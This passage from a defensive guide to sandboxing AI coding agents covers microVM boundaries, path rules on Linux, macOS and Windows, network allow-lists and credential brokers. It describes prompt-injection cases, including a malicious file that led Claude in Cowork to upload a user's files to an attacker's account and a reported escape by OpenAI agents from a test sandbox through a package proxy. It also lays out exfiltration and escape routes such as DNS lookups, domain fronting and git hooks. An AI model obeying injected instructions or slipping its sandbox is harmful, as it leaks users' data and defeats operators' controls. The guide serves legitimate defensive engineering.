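1. **Hypervisor.** The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, gives each sandbox its own Linux kernel. The agent can obtain administrator rights inside, because the protection lies in the wall of the virtual machine and not in user accounts within it.
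2. **Network.** Each sandbox has a separate network, and outgoing TCP connections, which carry most web traffic, pass through a proxy on the host that applies the operator's policy. The policy also covers programs that ignore their proxy settings.
3. **Docker Engine.** Coding agents often need to build and run containers. Access to the host's Docker service would give them control of the host, so each microVM contains a Docker service of its own.
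4. **Workspace.** The operator can share a project folder for reading and writing, have the agent work on a private copy, or share no folder at all.
5. **Credential proxy.** The proxy on the host adds login details to requests for AI services after they leave the sandbox, so the keys need not be inside.

The microVM boundary has several deliberate openings. If a shared folder is writable, the agent edits the user's files directly. Processes inside can place text on the host's clipboard. By default they can also use the user's SSH agent, a program that holds login keys, to sign data, although the keys stay on the host. Local tool servers registered through Docker's MCP gateway run on the host, outside the virtual machine, so the microVM would not protect an operator who chose it to contain a stranger's tool server.

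### A comparison of five sandbox products

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares three microVM products, gVisor and one container product. Its threat model assumes a single operator running untrusted code on trusted infrastructure. It excludes attacks between customers who share a machine, leaks through the processor's timing and other physical behaviour, and attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes.

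They used six criteria: attack surface (how much the code inside can reach), leakage of information about the host, compatibility with extra Linux protections, published vulnerabilities, patch speed, and developers' use of fuzzing (feeding a program masses of unusual inputs to find bugs). They assessed the first three by running the products with default settings on one Linux server, relied on public records for the rest, and did not attempt any escapes.

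The table gives the main results as of May 2026. The engine is the component that isolates the code. "Escapes" are flaws that could let code affect the host, whether or not anyone has demonstrated a complete attack.

| Product and engine | Type | Risky system features reachable, of 14 | Host details leaked, of 28 | Engine flaws in 24 months (escapes) | Default engine version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
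| Arrakis, Cloud Hypervisor | MicroVM | 12 | 1 | 2 (1) | Unchanged for 471 days |
| E2B, Firecracker | MicroVM | 7 | 0 | 2 (2) | Unchanged for 399 days if self-hosted |
| microsandbox, libkrun | MicroVM | 11 | 0 | 0 | Updated every 1–3 months |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 5 | 2 | 3 (0) | Current |
| Daytona, runc | Container | 11 | 10 | 4 (4) | Current |

Equal reachability scores can reflect different risks to the host, because the probes ran inside the sandbox, where a microVM's guest kernel handles system calls. The score of 11 for microsandbox therefore mostly applies to a guest kernel whose compromise the host can survive, while Daytona's 11 applies to the host's own kernel. Containers are also exposed to many more flaws than the table shows. About 3,500 Linux kernel vulnerabilities became public in the same 24 months, and any that an ordinary program can trigger may matter to a container.

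Some of Daytona's weakness comes from Daytona itself, not from containers in general. It starts its containers in a privileged mode that switches off Docker's usual system-call filter. An operator would have to change Daytona's source code to add five of the seven extra Linux protections.

Firecracker had the tightest measured filter, permitting 55 system calls compared with gVisor's 84. Despite this small attack surface, both of its recent flaws could potentially let code escape. One was in a virtual device and the other was in the helper program that confines Firecracker itself.

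Patch speed depended mainly on the product. The makers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor released fixes on the day they announced the flaws, which is normal when developers wait for a fix before announcing a flaw. Arrakis had stayed on one version of Cloud Hypervisor through 12 newer releases, so it lacked fixes for two serious flaws. Self-hosted E2B had gone at least 44 days without the fix for a serious Firecracker flaw. gVisor's developers had shipped fixes for four recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before the flaws became public.

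Fuzzing records help interpret the low vulnerability counts. Of the five engines, only gVisor had continuous fuzzing with public results. Cloud Hypervisor had 18 fuzzing programs, but its automated checks compiled them without running them. An outside auditor found the engine's potential escape by hand, in a component that one of those programs covered. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no published flaws, public fuzzing or academic studies for libkrun, so they treat its count of zero as missing evidence.

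gVisor was the only product to pass their test for resistance to escape without reservations, although they regard microVMs as the stronger type of isolation. The pass rests on small numbers, and on a threshold they set themselves: no published escapes in 24 months, plus either continuous fuzzing or a tight system-call filter. They decline to give an overall ranking. A more dependable lesson for an operator is to check how quickly a product adopts engine updates, because a strong type of isolation does little good if the installed version has a known hole. The study did not cover Seatbelt, bubblewrap or WebAssembly, so its figures cannot be carried over to an agent that uses one of these on a laptop.

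## Filesystem access

Whichever technology enforces the boundary, the operator has to decide which files the code can read and which it can change. Restricting reads protects secrecy, because code cannot leak client records it cannot open, while restricting writes protects integrity by limiting which files the code can corrupt or delete.

Running another program inside the sandbox gives the invoice script little extra access, because the same restrictions apply to that program. The larger danger is that the script writes a file that something outside the sandbox later runs with the accountant's full access. Control over what runs later therefore depends mostly on the script's write permissions.

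OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a rule format for Codex with three settings for a path. "Read" lets commands open files and list directories, "write" also lets them create, change, rename and delete files, and "deny" blocks all access. The format has no separate setting for execution, which would do little to restrict scripts because an interpreter such as Python can run any script it can read. Where rules overlap, the one for the narrower path applies, so an operator can allow writing throughout a project and still block one file inside it.

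### Wide reading and narrow writing

By default, Codex can read files almost anywhere but write only in the workspace and temporary directories. Claude Code's shell sandbox has similar defaults once a user turns it on. Both restrict writes more than reads, mainly for compatibility. A build command may read compilers, shared libraries and settings from all over the disk, and these are hard to list in advance. It usually writes in far fewer places.

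Wiesen moved Codex's Windows commands to separate user accounts. Windows does not normally let one user read another's profile folder, so even simple reads would often have failed. The setup program now grants the new accounts read access to the real user's profile and the main system and program folders.

Broad read access exposes many secrets. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Filesystem Security*, cites research by Bitwarden, a password-manager company, showing that coding agents routinely inherit access to cloud credentials, SSH keys, shell history and .env files, where developers often keep passwords. On the accountant's laptop, the script could also read browser data and other clients' records. Anthropic provides no built-in list of credential files to block, so users must name the files themselves.

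By default, neither product lets sandboxed commands connect to the internet without permission, so a command may be able to read a secret but not send it out. Secrecy then depends on the network rules, though a command could also copy a password into a project file that the user might later publish. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs both network and file limits, because without network limits a compromised agent could send out SSH keys, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

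Operators can restrict which files an agent can read. In Claude Code, they can block the whole home directory and then allow the current project. In Codex, they can block the entire disk and then allow a "minimal" set of system paths that common tools need. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* reported in April 2026 that Codex could read almost anything on a computer whatever its configuration. Vaughan's article from the same month describes new rules for blocking reads in Codex version 0.125, so Duke may have tested an earlier version. An operator can check whether blocking works by having the agent run a command that tries to open a harmless blocked file.

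Patterns are less reliable than exact paths for blocking files. An operator might use a pattern to block every .env file in a project. On Linux and Windows, however, Codex may turn the pattern into a list of matching files before the sandbox starts, searching only to a set depth. The list would not include files that lie deeper or that another program creates later.

### How Linux enforces a path rule

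Consider a rule that allows reading everywhere and writing only in the project folder, except in its .git directory. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, and Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model*, describe the main parts of the Linux version. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Bubblewrap creates a mount namespace, the command's own view of the disk.
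2. It mounts the disk in that namespace as read-only.
3. It mounts the project folder on top, this time with writing allowed.
4. It mounts .git on top of that, again as read-only.
5. A helper program gives up the ability to gain new privileges, installs a seccomp filter and starts the command.

When the command tries to write to a file, the kernel finds the mount that contains the file and refuses the write if that mount is read-only. To block reading as well, a sandbox can cover a folder with an empty one. According to Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a program that tries to read a blocked file on Linux typically gets the error "No such file or directory".

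This method cannot directly protect files that do not exist yet, because a mount needs an existing path to cover. Claude Code therefore places an empty read-only file at each such path while a command runs. If someone kills the session before cleanup, these placeholders remain and can stop Claude Code from saving its own settings.

Anthropic's standalone sandbox runtime builds its list of blocked paths once, at launch. Anthropic warns that on Linux the list does not cover anything the session creates later, such as a second repository that a command downloads into the project. An operator should review such files after an unattended run.

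Codex can use Landlock on machines where bubblewrap does not work. Landlock's rules grant access to whole directory trees, so they cannot easily express a read-only folder inside a writable one. Codex refuses to run commands if the available mechanism cannot enforce the combination of rules that applies to them.

### How macOS enforces it

On macOS, Codex writes a Seatbelt profile for the command and passes it to the system program sandbox-exec. In Vaughan's simplified example, the profile starts by denying everything. It then allows reading in general and writing under the project's path, but denies writing to .git and .codex inside the project. The last line denies network access.

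A blocked read typically fails with the error "Operation not permitted". Since the kernel checks each operation as it happens, a rule can cover a file that did not exist when the command started. The macOS rules in Anthropic's runtime therefore protect repositories created during the session. Changing the rules is easy, because Codex only has to generate a different profile.

### How Windows enforces it

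Windows had no ready-made equivalent, and Wiesen rejected three candidates, including AppContainer and Windows Sandbox. AppContainer, as described earlier, was too narrow. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, offers stronger isolation and runs almost any software, but Codex has to work on the user's actual files with the user's installed tools. Making these available would have required setup inside the virtual machine and a bridge back to the host. Windows Home editions also don't include Windows Sandbox.

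The third candidate was integrity levels, which Windows assigns to processes and files to rank how trusted they are. A low-integrity process cannot write to a medium-integrity file, even if the file's ordinary permissions would allow it. Codex could have run its commands at low integrity and relabelled the workspace to match, but that would have opened the workspace to every other low-integrity process on the machine.

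The design Wiesen built instead relies on security identifiers, or SIDs, the labels that Windows uses for users and groups in each file's permission list. It also uses the token, an object that records a process's identity and privileges. The design has four steps:

1. Codex's setup creates a synthetic SID named sandbox-write, which belongs to no real user.
2. It gives sandbox-write permission to write, execute and delete in the workspace and any other folder the operator has made writable.
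3. It explicitly denies sandbox-write permission to write to .git, .codex and .agents in the workspace.
4. Codex starts each command with a write-restricted token, which makes Windows perform an extra check on every write.

A write must pass two checks. The account that owns the token must have permission, and so must at least one SID on the token's restricted list, which includes sandbox-write. Suppose the invoice script tries to overwrite a client record outside the workspace. In Wiesen's first version, the command ran under the user's own account, so the first check would pass because the accountant can change the record. The second would fail because the record's permissions do not include sandbox-write. The second check does not apply to reads, so the design still allows broad read access.

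The restricted list also contains Everyone, a built-in group, so the second check passes in any folder where Everyone can write. Vaughan (2026) notes that Everyone often has write access to temporary folders and some older paths. Codex may warn about such folders, and OpenAI's *Windows* advises removing Everyone's write access where appropriate.

Wiesen lists other drawbacks. The permissions are real changes to the user's disk, and applying them to a large workspace can be slow. Changing the rules later may mean repeating that work.

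The current version keeps the write-restricted token but runs commands under dedicated accounts, mainly so that the Windows firewall can block their traffic. Separate accounts also affect what the commands can read. According to *Commit Graph*, a log of changes to Codex's code, the developers stopped granting these accounts access to the folder of SSH keys because OpenSSH, the program that uses the keys, reports a problem when another user can read them. This compatibility fix also stopped the commands from reading one of the most valuable folders on a developer's machine.

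### Files that run later

Even when a path rule works correctly, sandboxed code can escape its limits through delayed execution, by writing a file that a program outside the sandbox later runs or uses as instructions. Git hooks, for example, are scripts in .git/hooks that Git runs at set moments, such as when a developer saves changes with a commit. If sandboxed code could add a hook, it would run with the developer's full access the next time they made a commit in their own terminal. Docker warns that hooks do not appear in the output of git diff, the command developers normally use to review changes.

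Other files take effect when an agent reads them. The .codex directory can hold settings for Codex, and .agents can hold skills. A script that can edit these could loosen the rules for its next run or leave instructions for a later session. Sandboxes therefore have protected paths, which are read-only locations inside the workspace. The table compares the defaults of Codex, Claude Code's shell sandbox and a Docker sandbox that shares the user's project folder directly.

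| Files in the workspace | Codex | Claude Code | Docker, shared folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git data | All of .git is read-only | Hooks and configuration are read-only | Writable |
| The agent's own settings and skills | .codex and .agents are read-only if they already exist as directories | Settings, skills, custom agents, commands and hooks are read-only | Writable |
| Editor settings, such as .vscode | Writable | Read-only | Writable |
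| Build files and automated test settings | Writable | Writable | Writable |

Codex's sandbox blocks writes to .git, so commands inside it cannot make commits. Claude Code's narrower protection allows commits but leaves the project's recorded history open to damage. A git merge still fails if it needs to replace a protected file, such as a skill in .claude/skills, and the user has to run it outside the sandbox.

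These lists have grown as developers noticed omissions. Bolin first made .git read-only on macOS in *feat*, a change to Codex's code, and noted that .git can also be a small file pointing to a directory elsewhere. Codex now protects both that file and the directory it points to. Protection for .agents reached Windows later than macOS and Linux, and a developer discovered the gap while writing documentation. Claude Code also blocks files that would make Git treat the workspace itself as a repository.

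No list can cover every file that might run later, because writing such files is often the agent's job. For example, a coding agent may have good reason to edit a build file, which lists the commands to run when someone builds the project. Docker recommends treating files from a sandbox like a contribution from an untrusted stranger, and reviewing them before building, committing or opening the project in an editor.

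Exceptions to the sandbox can create the same problem. Anthropic warns operators against exempting a script that is in the working directory, because Claude could edit the script and then run it with full access.

### Links, caches and leftovers

A file can have more than one path, and a rule written for one path may not cover the others. A symbolic link is a file that points to another location. If the accountant's project contains a link to a folder of client records, a sandbox that checks only the link's own path could let a script change those records. Docker Sandboxes does not follow symbolic links out of the shared folder. On macOS, Seatbelt checks the location a path finally leads to, so a rule meant to cover /tmp has to name /private/tmp, the directory that /tmp links to.

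Hard links are more difficult because they are two equal names for the same file, and neither is the original. Docker warns that if one name is in a shared workspace and the other is outside it, the agent can read and change the file through the workspace, and Docker's file access policies do not prevent this. An operator with sensitive files should check for hard links before sharing a folder.

Package managers keep downloaded software in a cache, usually in the home directory, so that several projects can use it. A command that installs packages may fail if it cannot write to this cache. However, if a sandboxed command altered a cached package, an unsandboxed build in another project might later run the altered version. Giving each sandbox its own cache avoids this, though each sandbox must then download packages again.

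Temporary directories need the same attention, since most programs are designed to write to one. Codex includes the system-wide /tmp in the workspace by default, though an operator can deny access to it. Claude Code sets a separate temporary directory for each user's sandboxed commands. This keeps the commands' files apart from those of unsandboxed programs, but one skill may still have access to files left by the previous one.

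State can also persist inside an isolated machine. In Docker Sandboxes, everything outside the shared folder persists across restarts until the user deletes the sandbox. If a skill replaces a tool inside the machine, a later, unrelated job may run the replacement. Deleting the sandbox between jobs removes such changes, but not anything stored on the host. For supported agents, Docker also shares a store of skills with the host, so an operator should check whether code in the sandbox can change it.

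### When the task needs broad write access

Some skills cannot work under a narrow rule. A skill that renames a function throughout a program may have to edit hundreds of files, and nobody knows which until it has searched them all, so the operator has to allow writes to the whole project. Protected paths still apply, and the operator can block reading outside the project, but the skill could still introduce a mistake or a hidden change into any source file.

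Harmful deletions are even harder to prevent. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old drafts, and it also deletes the only copy of a current report. The user authorised the command and it stayed inside the workspace, so the sandbox would allow it. Claude Code asks for confirmation before some deletions that target critical locations, such as the home directory, but ordinary project files don't count as critical. Landlock can let a program write to a file without letting it delete the file, but the program can still erase the file's contents.

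Recovering a deleted file depends on having another copy. OpenAI recommends write access by default only in folders under version control, and read-only access elsewhere. Git can restore only work that someone has committed, which usually excludes the many files that projects tell it to ignore.

A snapshot, which records the state of a folder at one moment, can protect these files too. An operator can take one before each run and restore it if something goes wrong. The snapshot has to be stored where the sandboxed code cannot write, or the same mistake could destroy both the files and the snapshot. Restoring it discards any good work done since, and cannot take back data that has already left the machine.

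If the agent works on a disposable copy, the original never changes during the run. Docker's clone mode, for example, gives the virtual machine read-only access to the user's Git repository, and the agent edits a private clone there. The user can then fetch the agent's commits and decide what to merge. A hook that the agent adds to its clone never reaches the user's repository, and a mistaken deletion affects the original only if the user merges it.

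Clone mode does not protect secrets. The agent can still read the entire original folder, including .env files and others that Git ignores, so secrets need to be kept elsewhere. The user also has to review the changes. For the renaming skill, clone mode is still a considerable improvement, because the user can read the changes and run the program's tests in isolation before accepting anything.

### The invoice skill's rule

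The invoice skill needs much less than a coding agent, so its rule can be strict about reading as well as writing.

| Path | Access |
|---|---|
| The folder with this quarter's 24 invoices | Read |
| The skill's own folder, its installed packages and the system files they need | Read |
| The spreadsheet of totals | Write |
| A private temporary folder, which the accountant deletes after each run | Write |
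| Everything else, including other clients' records, mail, browser data and the agent's settings | None |

The accountant should start the agent in an empty folder. Codex and Claude Code normally make the starting folder writable, so starting in the invoice folder would expose the invoices to the faulty cleanup step unless another rule protected them.

On Linux, a sandbox can give a script write access to a single spreadsheet only if the file exists before the run, because the sandbox has to mount it. Many programs save a document by creating a new file and renaming it over the old one, which fails when the old file is writable but its folder is not. The script can instead build the spreadsheet in the temporary folder and copy its contents into the permitted file.

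The script can still overwrite last quarter's totals if they are in that file, so the accountant should keep a copy the sandbox can't reach. The spreadsheet can also take effect later, when it is opened, because formulas can refer to outside data and some formats can contain macros. The accountant should save it in a format without macros and decline any prompt to update external links when opening it.

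## Network access and credentials

The invoice skill's file rule still lets its script read 24 invoices, which include suppliers' names, bank details and prices. The rule for egress, the network traffic leaving the sandbox, determines whether those details can leave the laptop. Limiting egress also stops code from downloading unreviewed code and from acting on other systems, for example by deleting records in an online accounting service.

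Network limits also depend on file limits, because code that can edit startup files or the agent's settings can arrange to run later outside the sandbox. Claude Code lets users turn off the file limits but keep the network limits. Anthropic warns that even an administrator's lock on the list of permitted domains does not fully prevent code from bypassing the network limits this way, because the lock applies only to commands inside the sandbox.

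### No network, an allow-list or open access

Code with no network access can't send anything out directly, and the operator has no list of allowed destinations to maintain. However, many jobs fail, including any that installs a package or looks up a current price. Open access lets every job run but leaves the file rules as the only protection for secrets. An allow-list permits connections only to named destinations, so its protection depends on which destinations are listed.

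According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, Codex tasks that run on OpenAI's servers can have no internet access, access to an allow-list of domains, or access to all domains. Operators can write the list themselves or start from a preset of 71 domains that developers commonly use to download software. The preset includes github.com, gitlab.com and bitbucket.org, where anyone can open an account and store data.

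On a user's own machine, an operator can accidentally give Codex open network access because the proxy that filters traffic is a separate setting. OpenAI explains that turning on network access without the proxy gives commands unrestricted outbound connections. The proxy setting has no effect unless network access is also on.

An allow-list also needs a rule for unlisted destinations. Claude Code's list starts empty, and in manual mode it prompts the user for a decision the first time a command tries a new domain. A strict setting blocks unlisted domains without prompting. In auto mode, Claude names the domains a command needs, and the classifier evaluates them together with the command. Approval opens those domains for that command only, which is much narrower than the access a user grants by choosing "don't ask again".

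Companies also handle unlisted domains in other ways. OpenAI (2026) reports that its staff run Codex with lists of expected and forbidden domains, and that unfamiliar domains need approval. It logs the proxy's decisions to see how often the sandbox blocks or interrupts work. GitHub restricts its Copilot cloud agent with a firewall by default. If the firewall blocks something, GitHub adds a warning to the agent's pull request (a proposed set of code changes), so the reviewer learns that the agent tried to connect somewhere unexpected.

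### One request through Claude Code's proxy

Suppose the invoice script runs in Claude Code's sandbox on Linux and wants today's exchange rates. The request goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code starts the script in a separate network namespace, which has no connection to the laptop's network.
2. It sets environment variables such as HTTPS_PROXY, which tell programs to send their traffic to a proxy. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, and a relay program connects the two through a Unix socket, a connection point for programs on the same machine.
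3. The script asks the proxy to connect to the exchange-rate website, giving its hostname.
4. The proxy compares the hostname with the allowed and denied domains. If the connection isn't permitted, the script receives an error.
5. The proxy looks up the website's address, and refuses if the name leads only to local addresses.
6. Otherwise the proxy connects and passes the encrypted data back and forth without reading it.

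The missing connection in step 1 enforces the restriction, so a script that ignores the variables in step 2 gets an error such as "Network is unreachable". On macOS, Seatbelt enforces it by blocking every connection except the one to the proxy.

The design also stops some harmless programs from connecting. Most database drivers and the plain ssh program ignore the proxy variables, so they can't reach even a permitted host. An operator can exempt such a command from the sandbox, but this also removes the limits on its file access.

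Claude Code's web-fetching tool doesn't pass through this proxy. Like the file tools, it runs outside the sandbox and follows permission rules. If a user allows the tool to fetch from a domain, Claude Code also adds that domain to the sandbox's list, but not the reverse. A user who only wanted the model to read a website therefore also lets every sandboxed script send data to it.

Step 4 has a weakness because the proxy relies on the hostname that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that hostile code may be able to reach an unlisted host through domain fronting, which hides the real destination behind a permitted name. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can check for this. Operators can supply their own decrypting proxy, but Claude Code's domain lists, prompts and local-address check do not apply to traffic that goes through it.

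### The Windows firewall design

Wiesen's first Windows prototype for Codex also set proxy variables, but it didn't block direct connections. The variables pointed to an address where no program was listening, so that package installers and similar tools would fail and the user would have to approve the operation. The prototype also made Git's SSH connections fail and placed dummy versions of two remote-login programs ahead of the real ones.

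This stopped a lot of ordinary traffic, but a program with its own networking code could still connect, even if its author meant no harm. Wiesen calls the protection "advisory".

Windows Firewall could enforce a network block. Wiesen had avoided it because setting it up requires administrator rights, and he wanted Codex to work without them. He also found no firewall rule that would match only the sandboxed commands. Windows cannot match a rule to the synthetic SID that marks a sandboxed command's token. A rule for codex.exe would not cover Git or Python. A rule for python.exe would block every Python program on the machine, and a rule for the user's account would block the user's other programs.

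The redesign therefore runs the commands as a different Windows user. During setup, which now needs administrator approval, Codex creates two local users, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline, and adds firewall rules that block all outbound traffic from the offline one. It encrypts both passwords and stores them where neither user can read them.

On Windows, Codex could not reliably start a restricted command directly under another account, so it starts a small helper program as the sandbox user. The helper creates the write-restricted token and launches the command. Any program that the command starts also runs as the sandbox user, so the firewall blocks it whatever networking code it uses.

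OpenAI's settings still offer both an "unelevated" and an "elevated" Windows sandbox. An operator who relies on the network block should check that Codex is using the elevated one.

### Name lookups, loopback and cloud metadata

Rules that restrict which websites a sandbox can reach can overlook Domain Name System (DNS) lookups, which translate a site's name into a numeric address before a program connects. A lookup can reach a server run by the domain's owner, who can see the name requested. Code can therefore send data out by encoding it in the names it looks up, even if the sandbox blocks every other connection.

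In Claude Code, the proxy looks up a domain name only after it has passed the allow-list, and the sandboxed command has no route for sending its own DNS queries. E2B, which hosts sandboxes for agents, lets customers send sandbox traffic through their own proxy, but only for TCP connections. DNS queries leave by the usual route, subject to E2B's allow and deny lists, so a customer who checked only the proxy's logs would miss them. Docker's *Network policies* describes an experimental filter that handles web traffic and blocks direct connections over other protocols.

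Loopback addresses, such as 127.0.0.1, connect a machine to itself. A database or test server there may accept connections without a password because its owner assumed only local programs could reach it. On Linux, each command in Claude Code's sandbox gets its own loopback network and cannot directly reach the host's services. On macOS, the setting that lets sandboxed commands use local ports opens all of them.

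A rented cloud server can usually fetch its own configuration from a metadata service at 169.254.169.254, and that configuration may include temporary credentials for the cloud account. If the sandbox runs on such a server, a rule that blocks "the internet" may leave this address open, because it is link-local, meaning that it works only within the local network.

The owner of a domain can point its name at any address, including a local one, so checking the hostname alone does not protect these local addresses. Claude Code's proxy therefore checks the address that a permitted name resolves to. It refuses loopback and link-local addresses, but allows an office server with a private address if the operator has listed the server's name. Codex's proxy also blocks private addresses unless the operator makes an exception. OpenAI calls its check best-effort because a name can resolve to one address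 during the check and another when the connection opens. It advises operators who expect hostile DNS to enforce the limit at a lower layer as well.

### What a permitted service adds

A permitted service can do things for the sandboxed code that the code can't do itself. Let *L* be the set of listed destinations, and let *S*(*d*) be everything that destination *d* will do at the code's request. The effective network reach of a process *p* is then:

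reach(*p*) = *L* ∪ ⋃ *S*(*d*), for every *d* in *L*

The symbol ∪ joins two sets, and ⋃ joins the sets *S*(*d*) for all listed destinations. The operator writes *L* but may know little about *S*(*d*). If a listed service forwards requests to a second service, *S*(*d*) also includes whatever the second service will do.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine. The machine's allow-list had to include Anthropic's API, which programs use to access its models, because Cowork can't work without it. The API also accepts file uploads. According to Anthropic, an outside party reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy checked that the destination was permitted, but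 not whose account would receive the files.

Anthropic now describes an allow-list entry as a "capability grant", because it permits every function the destination offers. Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy inside the virtual machine that decrypts traffic to the API and passes only requests carrying the machine's own session token. Anthropic's servers could not have made this check, because requests from Cowork look the same as requests from any other customer.

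The same problem affects any site where strangers can hold accounts. If an allow-list includes github.com so that an agent can download packages, sandboxed code may also be able to upload data to a repository that someone else controls.

A service may also have flaws that let code use it in ways its owner did not intend. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) discusses a package proxy, a server that downloads software for machines without internet access of their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test sandbox through flaws in one such proxy and then broke into the AI company Hugging Face. GitLab concludes that if code can take over a destination on the allow-list, it can reach everything that destination can reach. *S*(*d*) must therefore include everything an attacker could force the service to do, and nobody can list all of that.

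### Narrowing what a service will do

An operator can still make *S*(*d*) smaller. A program that only downloads packages doesn't need a package proxy's administration pages, configuration or the function that renews login tokens, and GitLab recommends blocking all three for such clients.

Codex cloud can also limit web requests by method, which specifies the type of action requested. Operators can allow only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally read information, and block methods such as POST, which normally send it. In OpenAI's example of a prompt injection, a bug report contains a command that would use POST to send the project's latest commit message to a stranger's server. The method limit would block that request even if the server were on the allow-list.

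Limiting a program to GET requests does not stop it from sending data out, because it can put text in the web address it requests. The limit helps most when the site's owner is honest and the attacker is another user. It blocks uploads that the site would have stored in the attacker's account, and text in an address ends up in the site's logs, which the attacker usually cannot read. If the attacker owns the site, the limit offers little protection.

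A proxy must decrypt an encrypted connection to enforce rules about HTTP methods or paths. Claude Code's built-in proxy does not decrypt connections by default. It has an experimental setting that decrypts them to insert credentials, but Anthropic says this setting adds no content filtering.

GitLab also advises restricting the service's own egress. If a package proxy can connect only to the registries it serves, code that takes it over can't reach the rest of the internet. This is probably the most valuable of GitLab's measures, since it works even against undiscovered flaws. Monitoring the proxy can reveal an attack in progress. Normal package traffic consists of short connections and small downloads, so GitLab suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large amounts of outgoing data and repeated requests for packages that don't exist.

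### Keeping credentials outside

Someone who steals a password or API key from the sandbox can use it from another machine until its owner revokes it, so keeping credentials out of the sandbox is safer than relying on egress rules to prevent leaks. An operator can block access to credential files and have Claude Code remove listed environment variables before each command.

For jobs that need to log in to a service, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a credential broker, which adds the credential to approved requests outside the sandbox, as Docker's credential proxy does. It warns that a secrets manager (a program that stores credentials in encrypted form) does not protect a key that the operator copies into the sandbox, because code there can read it.

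Claude Code's version of this is called masking. The sandboxed command receives a placeholder instead of the real key and includes it in its request. The proxy decrypts the request, replaces the placeholder with the key and forwards it to the server. If decryption is off, the placeholder reaches the server unchanged and the login fails, but the key stays secret.

An operator who gives the sandbox a placeholder instead of a real key should also list the hosts that may receive the key. Without that list, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key in requests to any permitted domain. A script could then send the placeholder for a software registry's key to an unrelated permitted domain, which would receive the real key.

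Anthropic's cloud sessions use a similar proxy outside the session's virtual machine. An operator stores a key as a "network secret" and lists the hosts that should receive it. Keys in ordinary environment variables don't have this protection, since any command can read them. According to Anthropic, sessions can generally reach the listed hosts even if the environment's network setting would otherwise block them, so adding a secret also widens the allow-list.

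Brokers prevent code from copying a key, but the code can still use the key's permissions while it runs. If the invoice script could send authenticated requests to an accounting service, it could delete records there without seeing the key. The broker therefore has to restrict the requests too, or hold a key with few permissions.

In Anthropic's cloud sessions, Git holds only a limited credential, which a proxy exchanges for the user's real GitHub credential. The proxy rejects API requests for repositories that the user has not attached to the session, as well as attempts to delete a branch (a separate line of work in a repository). In October 2025, Anthropic said that the proxy also checked that the agent pushed its changes only to the configured branch. The current documentation says that the proxy does not limit which branches a push can update, and refers operators to GitHub's branch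 protection. An operator who relied on the earlier description could leave the agent able to push to the main branch.

Narrow, short-lived tokens limit the damage when code inside the sandbox must hold a credential. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain and gives the virtual machine a single-session token with reduced permissions. Anthropic can revoke this token without logging the user out. OpenAI similarly uses a separate key to connect a sandbox to its agent service. Code in the sandbox can read this key but can use it only for that connection.

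### Codex cloud's two phases

Codex cloud separates the work that needs secrets and a network from the work that the model directs. As OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes it, a task runs like this:

1. Codex creates a container and copies the project into it.
2. The setup script runs with internet access and the operator's secrets, for example to install packages from a private registry.
3. Codex removes the secrets and applies the operator's network setting, which by default turns internet access off.
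4. The agent starts work, running commands and editing files.

If a prompt injection reaches the agent in step 4, the agent has no secrets to leak and, by default, no network connection to send data over. This order is also practical because many coding tasks need the network only to install dependencies.

The separation protects secrets from the agent but not from the packages that the setup script installs. A malicious package's installation script could run in step 2, with the network on and the secrets available. Operators should therefore pin package versions and give the setup script only the secrets it needs. Credentials left over from setup can also undermine step 3. Environment variables last through both phases, so the agent can read a key stored as a variable instead of as a secret. Files from setup also remain when the agent starts, so if the setup script saves a token in a configuration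 file, the operator should make sure that the script deletes it.

Anthropic's cloud sessions do the reverse with network secrets. The setup script never gets them, because the proxy that adds them isn't connected until Claude Code launches. A malicious package therefore can't use the secrets during installation, but the agent can send authenticated requests throughout its work. Codex's order suits jobs that need credentials only to install software, while Anthropic's is better when the agent must call a private service as it works.

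### The invoice skill's network rule

The invoice skill needs one website and no login, so its rule can be short.

| Traffic | Rule |
|---|---|
| Encrypted web requests to the exchange-rate website | Allow on the standard port, 443, and only for reading if the proxy can check methods |
| Name lookups | The proxy looks up the permitted name, and the script sends no queries itself |
| Every other website | Refuse without asking |
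| The laptop's own services, the office network and link-local addresses | Refuse |
| Credentials | None in the sandbox, and none for the proxy to add |

In Claude Code, the accountant should include the port in the allow-list entry, because an entry without one permits every port on that host. The strict setting prevents a prompt that the accountant might approve out of habit. The accountant should also check older permissions for the web-fetching tool, since they add domains to the list. The tool needs a separate permission rule, or the model could use it to contact other sites after seeing the script's output.

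Even with this rule, the script could put a supplier's bank details in the address of a request for an exchange rate. Anthropic acknowledges that any sandbox with outbound network access can leak data the agent can read. In this case, the details would go to the operator of the exchange-rate website. The author of a malicious skill could collect them only by running the site, breaking into it or finding a page where it displays what visitors send. A central bank's website is therefore a better choice than an unknown service that the skill's author recommends. A harmless script also reveals a little, because requesting a rate for each invoice's currency and date lets the operator see when the client was billed and in which currencies.

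The accountant can prevent this leak by splitting the job in two. One process downloads the complete table of rates and has no access to the invoices. Another reads the invoices and the table without network access. The two need separate temporary folders, or the downloader could pick up invoice data left over from the previous quarter and send it out.

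## Access to devices and local control interfaces

The accountant's laptop also has a camera, a microphone, a screen, a keyboard and a clipboard. It may have a graphics processor, USB equipment and a link to the accountant's phone. Code has device access if it can take input from any of these or send them commands, directly or through a program that manages them.

A camera or screen can reveal information that was never in a file. Code that controls the keyboard and mouse can operate open applications as if it were the user. The clipboard often holds a password the user has just copied. Code can also place text there that can take effect when the user pastes it into a window outside the sandbox.

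### Why file and network rules can miss a device

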